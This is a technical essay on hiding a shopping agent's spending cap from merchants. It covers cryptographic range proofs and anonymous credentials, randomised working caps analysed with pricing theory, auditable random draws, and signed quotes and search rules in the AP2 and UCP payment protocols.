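HashWires gives a weaker guarantee than a general zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that a statement is true and convinces the recipient even if a dishonest party chose the hidden number. ZKProof's *HashWires Range Proofs from Hash Functions* (2021) justifies the weaker guarantee by noting that people already trust the issuers of passports and other credentials. A mandate also depends on an honest signer, so this guarantee may be enough for a spending cap.

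### A range proof on a committed cap

A range proof shows that a hidden number lies between two limits. To use one here, the trusted surface puts a commitment to the cap in the mandate instead of the cap itself. The commitment hides the cap and prevents anyone from changing it later.

A Pedersen commitment uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *G* and *H*. People can add these points and multiply them by whole numbers, but can't feasibly work backwards from a multiple to the number that produced it. Nobody may know how many times *G* goes into *H*. To commit to a cap *M*, the trusted surface picks a large random number *r* and calculates

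*C* = *M* · *G* + *r* · *H*.

The random number prevents guessing, as the salt does in selective disclosure. For any other cap, some value of *r* would give the same *C*, so the commitment alone reveals nothing about *M*. But finding that other *r* would require knowing how *G* and *H* are related, which the agent doesn't know, so it can't later claim that the commitment contains a higher cap.

The recipient can also do arithmetic on the commitment without opening it. For a $200 cap and a $199 price, the check runs as follows:

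1. The trusted surface shows the user "$200", calculates *C* = 20,000 · *G* + *r* · *H*, and signs an open Payment Mandate that contains *C*. The agent receives the cap and *r*.
2. The merchant signs a checkout for 19,900 cents.
3. The credential provider or processor subtracts the price from the commitment. The result, *C* − 19,900 · *G*, equals 100 · *G* + *r* · *H*, which is a commitment to 100.
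4. The agent proves that the number inside this new commitment lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. The recipient learns that the cap covers the price, but not that 100 cents are left.

The agent can prove that the price is within the cap by writing the difference, the cap minus the price, in binary. For example, a difference of 100 is 64 + 32 + 4. The agent proves that 32 hidden digits are each 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed difference, which therefore can't be negative. Wang and Liu, in *FlashSwift*, list Bulletproofs among the range proofs that work this way and don't need a trusted party to set up the system.

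If the price were $201, the difference would be −100. Arithmetic on the curve wraps around, like hours on a clock, so −100 becomes a number with more than 70 digits. That number doesn't fit in 32 binary digits, so the agent can't produce a valid proof.

The user signs the commitment *C* together with the agent's public key, so a recipient knows that this user approved this hidden cap for this agent. Without the signature, an agent could make a new commitment to $10,000 and prove that $199 was within that cap. The proof must also refer to the checkout, so that nobody can reuse it for another order.

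Chalkias and colleagues report that a Bulletproofs range proof is 692 bytes, while a HashWires proof for numbers of up to 64 bits is 369 bytes. They also report that Bulletproofs proofs take orders of magnitude longer to create and check, but warn that a direct comparison is unfair because Bulletproofs offers a stronger guarantee. The difference in size hardly matters for a single purchase, but speed might matter more to a processor that checks thousands of payments a second.

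In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) proposes a similar proof for blockchain payments. A program would check the proof before releasing any money. In one example, an agent with a $500 limit proves that it may spend "at least $500". A seller of $120 shoes would learn far more from that proof than it needed to, so the proof should refer to the price rather than a round number near the cap. Acharya assesses his design's security by reasoning about possible attacks.

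In *MinMandate*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) built and measured a related system in which the user's wallet checks each payment without learning what the mandate allows or which mandate the payment comes from. The merchant receives a one-time ticket from the wallet and never sees the mandate. A payment took 197 milliseconds and used less than half as much data as under AP2, which suggests that hiding the terms from the wallet needn't make checkout noticeably slower. The paper is a preprint, and its experiments measured privacy and speed, not prices.

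### Proofs about documents that already exist

A range proof on a commitment requires the trusted surface to write a new kind of mandate. In principle, an agent could also use an ordinary mandate, which contains the cap as a plain number. It would prove that it holds a validly signed mandate with a cap of at least 19,900 cents, without sending the mandate.

Google's Longfellow is a proof system for documents signed with ECDSA, the signature type used in AP2's examples. Microsoft's Crescent also works with existing credentials. Both came out of work on digital identity, where a person might want to prove that she is over 18 without showing her date of birth. The figures below come from eid-privacy's *Longfellow*, a page by a Swiss research project on electronic identity, and from eid-privacy's *Crescent Longfellow Showdown* (2025).

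| System | Task | Time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longfellow | Prove possession of one ECDSA signature | About 60 milliseconds | Not given separately |
| Longfellow | Create a proof about a mobile identity document | About 1.2 seconds on a phone | About 300 KB |
| Longfellow | Check a proof | About 0.7 seconds on a Pixel 6 Pro | – |
| Crescent | Prepare an SD-JWT credential, once | 20 seconds on a workstation | 593 MB |
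| Crescent | Prepare a mobile driving licence, once | 140 seconds on a workstation | 1.1 GB |

Crescent's preparation step is a bigger problem for mandates than for driving licences, because a person can prepare a licence once and use it for years but signs a new mandate for each task. In AP2's sample purchase, the payment comes 13 seconds after the open mandate, while Crescent needs 20 seconds to prepare an SD-JWT. Those 20 seconds don't include the proof that the agent holds the right key, which AP2 requires. A monthly order of contact lenses would suit Crescent better, because the agent could prepare the mandate once for all 12 payments.

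Longfellow is fast enough for an online purchase, but a 300 KB proof is more than 400 times the size of one from Bulletproofs. *Longfellow ZK*, a set of slides for the internet standards body IETF, reports that developers had tested it on Android and iOS with limited memory and slower processor cores, and that external security reviews were still under way. The code uses only one processor thread, to save the phone's battery, according to Google's *Benchmarks*. A later set of IETF slides quotes a European plan to include Longfellow's method as an experimental feature in technical specifications for age verification.

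BBS is a type of signature designed for this kind of proof, and the signer has to use it instead of ECDSA. A holder can reveal only some of the signed values and create a new proof each time, which recipients can't link to earlier ones. Like SD-JWT, basic BBS reveals or hides a whole value, so a spending cap would still need a separate range proof. According to the IETF slides, Longfellow verified an ECDSA signature in 23.4 milliseconds on a Mac M4, and its times are close to those of BBS. The advantage of BBS is therefore its smaller, simpler proofs more than its speed.

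An extension of BBS could hide the cap from the company that signs the mandate. In a draft by Kalos, the other party commits to values and proves that it knows them, and the signer then signs them without seeing them. This might suit AP2's Trusted Agent Provider model, in which the agent's company signs on the user's behalf. The trusted surface on the user's phone could commit to a cap of $200, and the company's servers could sign the commitment without storing the number.

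Benchmarks from different systems are hard to compare. eid-privacy's *Proof-of-Concept for ZKPs* (2026) tested Longfellow against Noir, a more general tool for writing proofs, but ran Noir on a MacBook Pro instead of a phone. Longfellow was also designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, while the version of Noir in the test relied on elliptic curves, which are vulnerable to such attacks. The project's benchmarks include predicate proofs, which show that a hidden value meets a condition, and a proof that the cap is at least the price would be a predicate proof.

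### Hiding who is asking

Hiding the cap doesn't stop shops from recognising an agent and pooling what they learn about it. In slides on the European identity wallet, Lehmann points out that credentials based on salted hashes remain linkable even when they reveal different fields, because the issuer's signature and the user's public key stay the same. An issuer can work around this by giving the user's wallet a batch of credentials and having it use each one only once.

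mpratapa, in *Optional Privacy-Preserving Authorization for IntentMandate using Anonymous VDCs*, proposed a more thorough solution for early AP2. This is issue 120 on the project's public list of proposals. It compares a repeated signature to a "super-cookie", since an agent may ask dozens of merchants for prices and they could all recognise it. Under the proposal, a trusted issuer would sign one credential with a relative of BBS called BBS+. The agent would then derive a different proof for each merchant and tie it to that merchant's name, a one-time number and the contents of the Intent Mandate, so that a merchant couldn't pass it on to another.

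The scheme hides who is asking, but not any budget in her Intent Mandate. It also doesn't protect against tracking by IP address. Its prototype covers only the cryptography and involves no real merchants.

Issue 127 concerns selective disclosure based on a schema, which is a fixed description of the fields in a document. Selective disclosure combined with anonymous credentials could let an agent show a merchant only part of the user's instructions without revealing her identity. A schema could mark the budget as private, but a company enforcing the budget would still need to see it or receive a proof about it.

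Changes like these might not require new rules for the whole shopping process. UCP specifies where a mandate goes in a message but leaves its contents and selective disclosure to AP2. If AP2 replaced the plain cap with a commitment, UCP could probably carry the new mandate in the same place.

### What a valid proof reveals

A range proof hides the cap, but a successful purchase still shows the merchant that the cap is at least the price paid, $199 in this example. A merchant can probe for the cap equally well whether the mandate contains a number, a commitment or a chain of hashes.

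The proof can even make probing easier if the agent provides proofs on request. Suppose a merchant asks the agent to prove that it could pay $300 before quoting a price. The agent can't, so the merchant asks about $250, then $200, and learns the cap without risking a sale. An agent should create a proof only after the merchant has signed a checkout and the agent has decided to accept it.

A narrow range can also leak information about the cap. A proof that the difference between the cap and the price is between 0 and 2³² − 1 cents reveals almost nothing about how high the cap is. But if a developer used a range of 0 to 255 cents to save time, a valid proof for a price of $199 would reveal that the cap was no higher than $201.55. Every mandate should use the same wide range.

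The same commitment can help a user who wants to show that her budget is low. Suppose she has signed a $110 cap for a tent that normally costs $160. Her agent can prove that $120 minus the cap isn't negative, so the merchant learns that it can't charge more than $120 under this mandate, but not that the limit is $110. However, she could still sign a second mandate with a higher cap.

### Budgets that run down

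A limit on total spending is harder to hide because the amount left changes after each purchase, so a commitment to the original budget isn't enough. With a hidden budget of $700 for contact lenses, an agent could prove that each of 100 $50 orders is within $700 and still spend $5,000.

If one credential provider handles every payment, it can keep a running commitment to the user's remaining balance. After the first order, it subtracts 5,000 cents from the commitment to 70,000 and stores the result, which is a commitment to 65,000. The agent proves that the new balance isn't negative. The credential provider can add up what the user has spent, but it doesn't know how much she has left.

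Hiding the connection between the orders as well requires a balance that the agent carries with it. In one such design, each version of the balance has a secret serial number:

1. To buy the lenses, the agent reveals the serial number and proves that the hidden balance covers $50.
2. The credential provider checks that nobody has used this serial number before.
3. It then signs a new hidden balance, $50 lower, with a new serial number that it can't see.

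An agent that tried to reuse an old balance would have to reveal the same serial number twice. The credential provider would catch the repeat, but it couldn't tell which earlier orders came from the same user.

IETF's draft *ACT* (2026) describes Anonymous Credit Tokens, which are designed to hold a numerical balance that a client can spend in parts. They use a variant of BBS that avoids some slow calculations, but outsiders can't verify the tokens. This suits a credential provider that issues a balance and later checks it. A separate processor couldn't make its own check, which is the same trust problem the exact-price token has.

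If the agent carries the balance and crashes after the credential provider has recorded the old serial number but before the new balance arrives, the user may lose the rest of her budget and have to sign a new mandate. A refund also has to increase the hidden balance without letting the agent claim the same refund twice.

Limiting the number of purchases is simpler. IETF's *ARC Cryptography* (2026) describes credentials that a client can use only a fixed number of times, and the recipient can't link the uses to one another. Twelve uses with a limit of $80 each would cap the total at $960. To cap the total at $700, the user would need to lower the limit on each order, but neither she nor the credential provider would have to track a balance.

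Another option is to let a trusted company see the budget and make that company's accounts easier to inspect. IETF's *Attested Agent Payment Authorization* (2026), an individual draft, would have the company that executes payments keep records so that its running totals can be audited if challenged. An audit could reveal that the company miscounted, but this approach doesn't hide the budget.

### Opening the cap in a dispute

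Many disputes don't require anyone to reveal the cap. If the shoes are wrong, the signed checkout shows what the merchant promised to send. If the user claims that $199 was more than she authorised, an adjudicator can recheck the range proof against her signed mandate. For this, the companies must keep the proof and the commitment along with the usual receipts.

If the user says that she approved a cap of $150 and not $200, she or her agent would reveal the cap and the random number *r* to the adjudicator, who would recalculate the commitment and compare it with the one in the mandate. The merchant doesn't need to see either number. With HashWires, the adjudicator would need the seed and the digits of the cap.

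Signed threshold statements are less useful as evidence. The user could withhold the statement "at least $200" and claim that its hash was a decoy, unless the agent had already revealed the statement to approve the payment. The trusted surface could solve this problem by also adding a salted hash of the exact cap, which the agent would open only in a dispute.

Somebody has to keep the secret values until then. Aviv and colleagues require companies to retain mandates, checkout records and receipts in a form that nobody can alter, and hiding the cap adds *r* to the records they must keep. If only the agent has *r*, the agent could lose it or refuse to provide it, so the trusted surface should give the user her own copy.

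A hidden cap also makes some mistakes harder to notice. Suppose the trusted surface displays "$200" but commits to $2,000 because of a software error. If the cap were visible, the credential provider could show the user the limit it had received, and she would see the extra zero. When the cap is hidden in a commitment, every payment up to $2,000 would pass and no other company could detect the error. A wallet that holds the user's key could reduce this risk by recalculating the commitment from the displayed amount before signing.

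If the user also hides her identity, she may later need to prove that she was the buyer. Mpratapa's proposal gives her a different pseudonym with each merchant, derived from a secret in her credential. In a dispute, she can prove that a pseudonym belongs to her without revealing the secret. The proposal relies on her to provide this proof, so a merchant accusing her of fraud would have to identify her in some other way, such as by her delivery address.

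## Randomised caps and their cost to user control

Cryptography can hide a spending cap from the companies that check a payment, but a merchant can still estimate the cap from the prices the agent refuses. A randomised cap makes those refusals partly random. The user still signs a $200 limit, but software then randomly picks a lower working cap for the task, such as $137, and the agent refuses any price above it.

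The software may subtract random noise from the signed limit but never adds to it, so the most the user can lose is still $200.

### Why the noise only goes down

Differential privacy is a standard measure of how much a random answer reveals. Applied to caps, it compares two users with slightly different limits, *M* and *M*′. Anything a merchant might observe, *A*, has to be almost as likely with one limit as with the other:

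Pr(*A* | *M*) ≤ e^*ε* × Pr(*A* | *M*′) + *δ*

A small *ε* means the merchant learns little, and *δ* allows for rare failures. The strict version of the guarantee sets *δ* to zero.

*Privacy and Utility Tradeoff in Approximate Differential Privacy* (2018) explains that Laplace noise, which is as likely to raise a number as to lower it, meets the strict version of differential privacy. If the noise moves the cap by $20 on average, nothing the merchant sees is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a $200 limit as with a $180 one. But half the time the working cap would be above the $200 the user agreed to, and about one time in 40 it would be above $260.

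Noise that only lowers the cap can't meet the strict version of differential privacy. Suppose one user signs for $199 and another for $200. Only the second can ever have a working cap of $200, so a merchant that makes a sale at $200 knows which limit the user signed. In *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem*, Case, Honaker and Movahedi (2021) show that one-sided noise can still satisfy the weaker version if *δ* is large enough to cover the probability of these revealing cases.

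The weaker version requires large subtractions from a single cap. If the software subtracts a whole number of dollars from $0 to $80, each equally likely, the formula in Case and colleagues gives a *δ* of 1/81, or 1.2%, for limits $1 apart and 25% for limits $20 apart. In their examples, Case and colleagues aim for a *δ* of one in a million. With an *ε* of 0.5, reaching that *δ* would mean subtracting $25.40 on average to disguise a $1 difference, and $508 to disguise a $20 difference, which is more than the whole limit.

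*Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* tested how well noise hides an agent's private budget in 3,000 simulated negotiations. The agents added noise that could raise or lower their offers, used more of it in the early rounds, and capped every offer at the budget. Without noise, software analysing the offers estimated the budget to within a small margin about 82% to 83% of the time. With noise, it succeeded 33% to 40% of the time, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average. With noise, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell, from 97.0% to 90.4%.

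Cutting offers off at the true budget can reveal that budget. The paper's formal guarantee instead assumes a public ceiling at or above the budget. If the ceiling were above a shopper's limit, her agent could make offers that exceed that limit.

The simulation also doesn't show that noise saves money. The watching software took no part in the bargaining, so nobody used its estimates to set a price. Final offers rose slightly, from 89.0% to 90.8% of the budget. The paper counts this as a gain, but a buyer would pay more.

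### Making higher prices unprofitable

A randomised cap can lower the price even if it hides little, because a merchant that asks for a higher price risks losing the sale. Suppose the shoes cost the merchant $60, the user has signed a mandate with a $200 cap, and her agent accepts any price up to its working cap.

Now suppose the working cap is equally likely to be anywhere between $120 and $200. At a price *p* in that range, the merchant's expected profit is

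(*p* − 60) × (200 − *p*) / 80.

This is highest at $130. The sale succeeds 87.5% of the time, and the merchant earns $61.25 on average.

A different set of odds can bring the price down to $120. Let the chance that the working cap is at least *p* be

60 / (*p* − 60), for *p* from $120 to $200.

The chance of a sale is 100% at $120, 50% at $180 and 43% at $200. No working cap is above $200, so the remaining 43% of draws are exactly $200. At any price from $120 to $200, the merchant's expected profit is (*p* − 60) × 60 / (*p* − 60) = $60, so it has no reason to ask for more than $120.

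Software can make this draw with one random number, *U*, between 0 and 1. The working cap is $60 + $60/*U* or $200, whichever is lower. If *U* is 0.75, the working cap is $140.

Randomised caps hurt honest sellers with higher expenses. A small shop might pay $130 for the same shoes and charge everybody $150. That price is well within the $200 limit the user signed, but her agent refuses it one time in three.

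| Working cap | Merchant's best price | Chance of a sale at that price | Merchant's average profit | Chance that the agent accepts $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $200 | $200 | 100% | $140 | 100% |
| Evenly spread from $120 to $200 | $130 | 87.5% | $61.25 | 62.5% |
| Equal-profit odds | $120 | 100% | $60 | 66.7% |
| Always $120 | $120 | 100% | $60 | 0% |

To hold the merchant's earnings to $60, the agent can accept the $150 price at most two times in three. If it accepted more often, the merchant could earn more by charging $150.

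These odds apply a result from *Buyer-Optimal Demand and Monopoly Pricing* (Condorelli and Szentes, 2016). They studied a buyer who chooses the odds that she will value an item at each amount, up to some maximum. The seller sees those odds but not her actual value, and names one price. They found that the best odds for the buyer leave the seller indifferent between all the prices in a range, and they gave a version for a seller with production costs.

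The rule for holding a seller to a given profit also works for caps, because the seller cares only about the chance of a sale at each price. The original model's answer to which profit is best for the buyer doesn't apply, because a high draw in that model means the buyer values the item more, whereas a high working cap doesn't make the shoes worth more to the buyer. The $60 profit here is chosen to match the merchant's ordinary price of $120. Aiming for a $100 price would mean refusing the honest shop 56% of the time.

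Roesler and Szentes (2017), in *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing*, derived a demand curve of the same shape from a different model. The buyer can't control the item's value, but she can choose how much to learn about it before the seller sets a price. Suppose the item costs nothing to make and is equally likely to be worth anything from zero to $100. If the buyer knows its exact value, the seller charges $50. If she learns only as much as benefits her most, the price falls to about $20 and she always buys. Her average gain rises from $12.50 to about $30, although she sometimes pays more than the item turns out to be worth.

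A shop might be able to undo that kind of ignorance by giving the buyer more information. According to *Lemonade from Lemons* (2023), Terstiege and Wasser qualified the result by letting the seller do this. A working cap doesn't have this weakness, because a longer product description can't change a number the software has already drawn.

### What has to be true for the price to fall

The $120 price depends on several assumptions and is especially sensitive to the one about the merchant's costs. If the shoes actually cost the merchant $80, it earns $40 by charging $120 and an average of $51 by charging $200. It therefore charges $200, the worst price for the user, and loses the sale 57% of the time. With the evenly spread cap, the same change in cost raises the merchant's best price only from $130 to $140.

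Overestimating the merchant's cost is safer than underestimating it. If the odds are designed for a cost of $80, the merchant keeps its price at $120 whether its true cost is $80 or $60, but 43% of the time the agent refuses an honest shop that charges $150.

For a randomised cap to work, the merchant also has to know the odds. Condorelli and Szentes found that if the seller can't see the buyer's choice, the seller charges the maximum price and the buyer gains nothing. Randomised caps have a similar problem. If the merchant is going to charge $120, the user does better to switch the randomness off and never miss a purchase, so a merchant that suspects this has no reason to charge $120.

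In *The hold-up problem with flexible unobservable investments*, Krähmer (2024) later found a partial exception: a buyer can gain from a hidden choice if the cost of increasing her valuation rises steeply enough. Typing a higher limit has no such cost, so the exception is unlikely to help here.

A wallet could make the odds believable by publishing them and applying them to all its users, which wouldn't require revealing anyone's signed limit. A user who signed for $150 would have the same odds up to $150, and any higher draw would be set to $150. The merchant would earn $60 on average at any price from $120 to $150 and nothing above that, so it could do no better than charging $120 whenever the limit is at least $120. This kind of randomisation makes it safe for a merchant to know the signed limit.

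A merchant that earns $60 at every price could choose $200, but the model assumes that it breaks ties in the buyer's favour. The wallet can ensure this by moving one draw in a hundred from $200 to $120. The merchant still earns $60 at $120, but only $59.10 at $150 and $58.60 at $200.

The last assumptions are that there is one seller, one buyer and one offer. A competing seller with a lower price only helps the user, but competing buyers hurt her. Condorelli and Szentes found that the price goes to the maximum when several buyers want the same object and the seller must name a single price, so a user whose agent wants the last pair of a limited edition shouldn't expect much from a randomised cap. Allowing more than one offer reduces the cap's benefit the most.

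### Asking again until the draw is lucky

Suppose the software draws a new working cap for each offer. At $180, the agent accepts half the time. A merchant that gets a refusal can simply ask for $180 again, and the chance of at least one acceptance in five tries is

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

The merchant's average profit is about $116 instead of $60. Repeating a price of $200 five times raises the average profit to $131, with a 94% chance of a sale. Fresh draws therefore give the user almost no protection.

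The agent can't easily recognise this attack, because sellers have other reasons to repeat a refused price. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) describes an algorithm that repeats a refused price to discourage bluffing. A buyer who refuses in the hope of a later discount has to go without the item for several rounds.

The wallet should draw the random cap once per mandate and keep it, so that a merchant cannot get a new draw by changing the price by a cent, reissuing the checkout or moving the order to a sister shop. The merchant could also stall until the mandate expires and the user signs another, so the wallet should reuse the old draw if the new mandate is for the same item.

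### What a merchant can learn from a fixed draw

With one fixed draw, the merchant can't gain by repeating itself, but it can still probe with a falling price and collect nearly the whole working cap. Under the equal-profit odds, the average working cap is

120 + 60 × ln(140/60) ≈ $171,

so the merchant earns about $111 on average, almost twice what it would earn from a single offer. The evenly spread cap averages $160 and does better against this tactic, although it does worse against a single offer. Either way, the user pays far more than $120. The equal-profit odds work only if the agent considers one offer from each shop and then leaves for good.

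A merchant can find the working cap by probing, but this shows only that the signed limit is at least as high. If the user signs a new mandate each month, each with its own draw, the highest cap the merchant has seen gradually rises. With evenly spread draws, it averages about $194 after a year. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* similarly warns that, even with its noisy offers, someone who can link an agent's negotiations may eventually work out the budget.

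Keeping one draw for the whole year stops this leak, but a merchant that found a working cap of $170 in January could then charge $170 until December. For repeat purchases, the wallet either reveals the limit slowly or lets the merchant exploit one draw for longer.

### The most the user can lose

The limit on loss is the easiest of the four parts of user control to preserve. The signed mandate still sets a $200 limit, and the credential provider rejects anything above it. The working cap can be a second check in separate code. If that code fails, the user still has an ordinary $200 cap.

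The trusted surface could instead write the drawn figure into the mandate as the only limit, so the credential provider would enforce it. But a merchant that processes its own payments might then read the figure and quote a new price. A working cap must be kept at least as secret as an ordinary one, because it is exactly the most the agent will pay.

### Refusals without a reason

Randomised caps reduce predictability more than any other aspect of user control. A user who signed a mandate for up to $200 may see the shoes in a shop for $150 and find that her agent didn't buy them. Her friend, who signed an identical mandate and did nothing differently, may have got a pair from the same shop.

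Suppose the shoes are worth $190 to her. She loses a $40 gain with each refusal of the $150 price, so the rule costs her $13.33 on average whenever the honest shop is the only one with stock. She may also lose time, or not get the shoes before a birthday.

The wallet could tell the user afterwards that the working cap was $137, but she still wouldn't have the shoes. It can't ask her to approve $150 either, because a randomised cap works only if the refusal is final, at least for that shop. The same is true of a low cap shown to a merchant. The user has to accept in advance that her agent will sometimes turn down a price she would have been glad to pay.

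A user can sensibly take this risk with running shoes that many shops sell. The wallet should leave randomisation off for medicine, or for the only flight that gets her to a wedding.

### Whether she can understand the rule

Few people would understand the formula 60/(*p* − 60) on a confirmation screen, but the screen can describe its effect: "Your agent can always pay up to $120 and will never pay more than $200. Between those amounts, it may refuse at random, for example about one time in three at $150."

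That describes the agent's behaviour clearly enough, but whether the odds are good for the user depends on what the shoes cost the merchant. She is unlikely to know that, so someone else has to choose the odds, probably the wallet provider or the company behind the agent. She then has to trust that company's estimate of merchants' costs for every kind of product she buys.

### Checking that the draw was fair

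Randomised caps also let a dishonest provider pass off its own choices as chance. An agent's provider that earns a commission on each sale could set the working cap to $200 every time and claim it was drawn at random. It could also refuse a shop it disliked and blame a low draw. A user can't tell from a single result whether the draw was honest, since 43% of honest draws are $200.

Bias in the draws would show up over many mandates. Out of 1,000 draws, about 429 should be $200, and a count of 500 would be very hard to explain by chance. But such statistics can't settle one user's complaint.

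A committed draw can. Neither the wallet nor the user's device chooses the number alone:

1. The wallet picks a long random number and commits to it by sending the device its hash.
2. The device picks its own random number and puts both that number and the wallet's hash in the mandate before the user signs.
3. The wallet hashes the two numbers together, turns the result into a value of *U* between 0 and 1, and calculates the working cap.
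4. When the purchase is over or the mandate has expired, the wallet reveals its number. The device checks it against the hash and repeats the calculation.

If *U* is 0.75, the working cap was $140, so the agent followed the rule if it refused to buy at $150. If it bought at that price, it broke the rule, and the signed mandate is evidence of the breach. The committed draw also prevents redraws within a mandate, because the same two numbers always give the same cap.

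Alternatively, the wallet can use a verifiable random function, which computes a single result from the wallet's secret key and the mandate's reference number. The wallet can prove that the result is correct without revealing the key. But it must not choose the reference number, or it could try different ones until one gave a favourable result.

Both methods have gaps. A wallet could discard an unfavourable draw by claiming a technical fault and asking the user to sign again, so it needs to record abandoned mandates too. The audit also can't detect whether the wallet privately shared the working cap with a merchant. The audit has to wait, because revealing the numbers early would reveal the cap. If a year-long mandate has only one draw, the user may have to wait a year to check it.

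### Signing for less instead

A user could instead sign a mandate with a fixed cap of $120. A merchant that knew her cap would charge $120, just as it would under the equal-profit odds, and she could predict exactly what her agent would do. But her agent would never buy from the honest shop at $150.

The table shows her gain or loss on shoes worth $190 to her.

| Cap | Merchant with a $60 cost makes one offer | Honest shop asks $150 | Merchant with a $60 cost lowers its price in small steps |
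|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $120 | $70 | $0 | $70 |
| Fixed at $150 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Equal-profit odds, up to $200 | $70 | $26.67 on average | About $19 on average |
| Fixed at $200 | −$10 | $40 | −$10 |

If merchants make only one offer, the randomised cap is never worse on average than the $120 cap. It also beats the $150 cap unless she is more than about 69% likely to be dealing with the honest shop. If merchants probe, both lower caps easily beat the randomised cap, and they don't rely on merchants knowing and believing published odds.

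Other work on buying rules suggests the agent may not need a lottery. *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations* (Ichihashi and Smolin, 2025) studies software that uses a product's price and its value to the buyer to decide whether to recommend it. If the seller's cost is known, the best rule for the buyer is to recommend the product only at a price equal to that cost. The buyer then gets all the gains from trade, but even a tiny increase in the cost would end trade.

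When the software doesn't know the seller's cost, the best rule sets a fixed maximum price for each value a product could have to the buyer. Suppose the cost and the value are each equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $200. Ichihashi and Smolin's formula then sets the maximum at $100 for a product worth $200 and $75 for one worth $100. Under this rule, the software also buys some cheap products that are worth less than their price, which encourages sellers to keep prices low.

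The seller in this model can't predict a particular buyer's maximum price because it can't see how much she values the product, but that maximum isn't random. Hidden caps can have a similar effect. If 1,000 users have signed for different amounts and a merchant can't tell them apart, it can't be sure whether a particular user's agent will accept a given price. The odds of acceptance won't exactly match the equal-profit odds, but each user knows what her own agent will accept.

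## Signed quotes, comparison shopping and pricing rules as protection

Users can't count on keeping a spending cap secret, because a merchant may supply the shopping agent, process its own payments or work out the cap from refusals. But a merchant that knows the cap can't always raise its price to match. It may already have signed a quote for a lower price, the agent may refuse to pay more than a rival charges, or the law may restrict prices based on personal data.

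### A price the merchant has already signed

In version 0.2 of AP2, the merchant signs the checkout before it receives any mandate. Suppose it signs for $120, and its payment department then reads a $200 cap in the payment token. The merchant can't raise the price to $195, because the agent's two closed mandates both contain a hash of the $120 checkout. AP2 requires the merchant to reject a mandate whose hash doesn't match, so the merchant would need a new signature from the agent to charge more.

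The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) follows the same order when the merchant and the agent's platform both support its optional AP2 extension. Once they agree to use it, neither may return to an ordinary checkout during that session. The merchant's signature covers the whole checkout except the part reserved for AP2 data, so the merchant can't sign the list of items and leave the total open. The mandate the merchant gets back contains this signed checkout. UCP requires the merchant to confirm, before completing the order, that the signature is its own and that the items and totals match the current session.

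If the merchant has raised the total in the meantime, this last comparison fails and the order stops, so the user neither pays the higher price nor gets the shoes. The extension prevents an unnoticed price change but doesn't oblige the merchant to keep its offer open. A checkout expires after six hours unless the merchant sets a different time, and the merchant's system can also mark it as "canceled".

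### When the merchant can quote again

A merchant that has seen the cap can reject the payment and sign a new checkout at $195. The agent can defend itself by refusing to pay this merchant more than the first signed total for the same order. It can make an exception for a difference it can verify, such as sales tax after a change of address. With this rule, the agent will occasionally lose a purchase when a merchant corrects an honest mistake.

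A merchant could also stall an agent until a rival's quote expired, and would then face less competition when it quoted again. An agent can collect quotes from several shops at once, because asking for a price doesn't require a mandate. But once it has presented an open mandate, AP2 forbids it to present another until it receives a rejection, and the rule requiring merchants to send receipts has no deadline. A short deadline would reduce this risk.

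Signed quotes give less protection for repeat purchases, because each checkout covers a single order. A merchant that sells contact lenses for $50 in January and sees an $80 cap can sign a higher price in February. The agent could refuse large increases, but the protection depends on which earlier price it uses for comparison. A limit of 5% above the previous order lets the merchant raise the price from $50 to $80 over ten reorders, while a limit of 5% above the first order keeps the price at or below $52.50 unless the user approves more.

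The signature doesn't protect a buyer whose budget the merchant already knows. If the agent has mentioned $200 in conversation, the merchant can sign a $195 checkout that passes every test. UCP also lets the platform send details about the buyer and "attribution" data, such as advertising campaign identifiers and click IDs. A merchant that receives these before setting its price could use them to estimate what the buyer would pay. The agent should get a signed quote before it discusses anything else, and send only what the merchant needs to calculate the bill.

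### A buying rule below the cap

The user can sign a mandate with a $200 cap while her agent applies a stricter acceptance threshold of its own. The credential provider enforces the cap. The agent keeps its threshold out of the mandate and adjusts it as it learns more about prices.

Suppose three shops would charge $195, $140 and $130 for the same shoes, including tax and delivery, and the agent visits them in that order. Based on past prices, the agent expects any new shop's price to be equally likely to fall anywhere between $120 and $200. Each quote stays valid while the agent checks other shops.

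An agent that uses the cap as its buying rule stops at the first shop and pays $195. A more careful agent compares the cost of visiting another shop with the saving it can expect. If its best quote so far is *b*, the chance that the next shop is cheaper is (*b* − 120)/80. When the next shop is cheaper, the average saving is (*b* − 120)/2. The expected saving from one more visit is therefore

(*b* − 120)² / 160.

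| Best quote so far | Expected saving from one more shop | If a visit costs $1 | If a visit costs $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $195 | $35.16 | Keep looking | Keep looking |
| $140 | $2.50 | Keep looking | Buy |
| $130 | $0.63 | Buy | Already bought |

At $1 a visit, the agent's threshold is $132.65, the price at which one more visit would save $1 on average. It makes two more visits after the first shop and buys at $130. Including $2 for those visits, she spends $132, or $63 less than she would have paid at the first shop.

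At $3 a visit, the threshold is $141.91, so the agent buys at $140 and never sees the $130 offer. The third visit would have saved her $7 after its cost, but on average another visit at that point loses 50 cents.

A visit may cost a software agent only a few cents. If it cost five cents, the threshold would fall to $122.83, and the agent would need about 28 visits on average to find a price that low. Few products have that many sellers, so the agent should check every shop it trusts and take the best price, as long as the earlier quotes don't expire and the shoes don't sell out.

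None of these thresholds depends on the $200 cap, so the first shop still can't sell to this agent at $195 even if it learns the cap. The useful number for a shop is now the threshold. A shop that normally charges $120 and learns that the agent will pay $132.65 could charge an extra $12, compared with an extra $80 for an agent that buys at any price within the cap.

The expected range of prices is the weak point. If every shop knew the cap and quoted $195, visiting more shops wouldn't help, and the agent could recognize $195 as unusually high only from a record of earlier prices. That record should cover several shops, since one merchant can manipulate its own price history.

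### Waiting for a better price

The agent may also do better by buying later. Suppose the best quote is $130 and the shoes are worth $150 to the user, so buying now leaves her $20 better off. Past prices suggest a 40% chance that the shoes will drop to $110 next week and a 10% chance that they will sell out. Otherwise they will still cost $130. If she waits, her average gain is

0.4 × $40 + 0.5 × $20 = $26.

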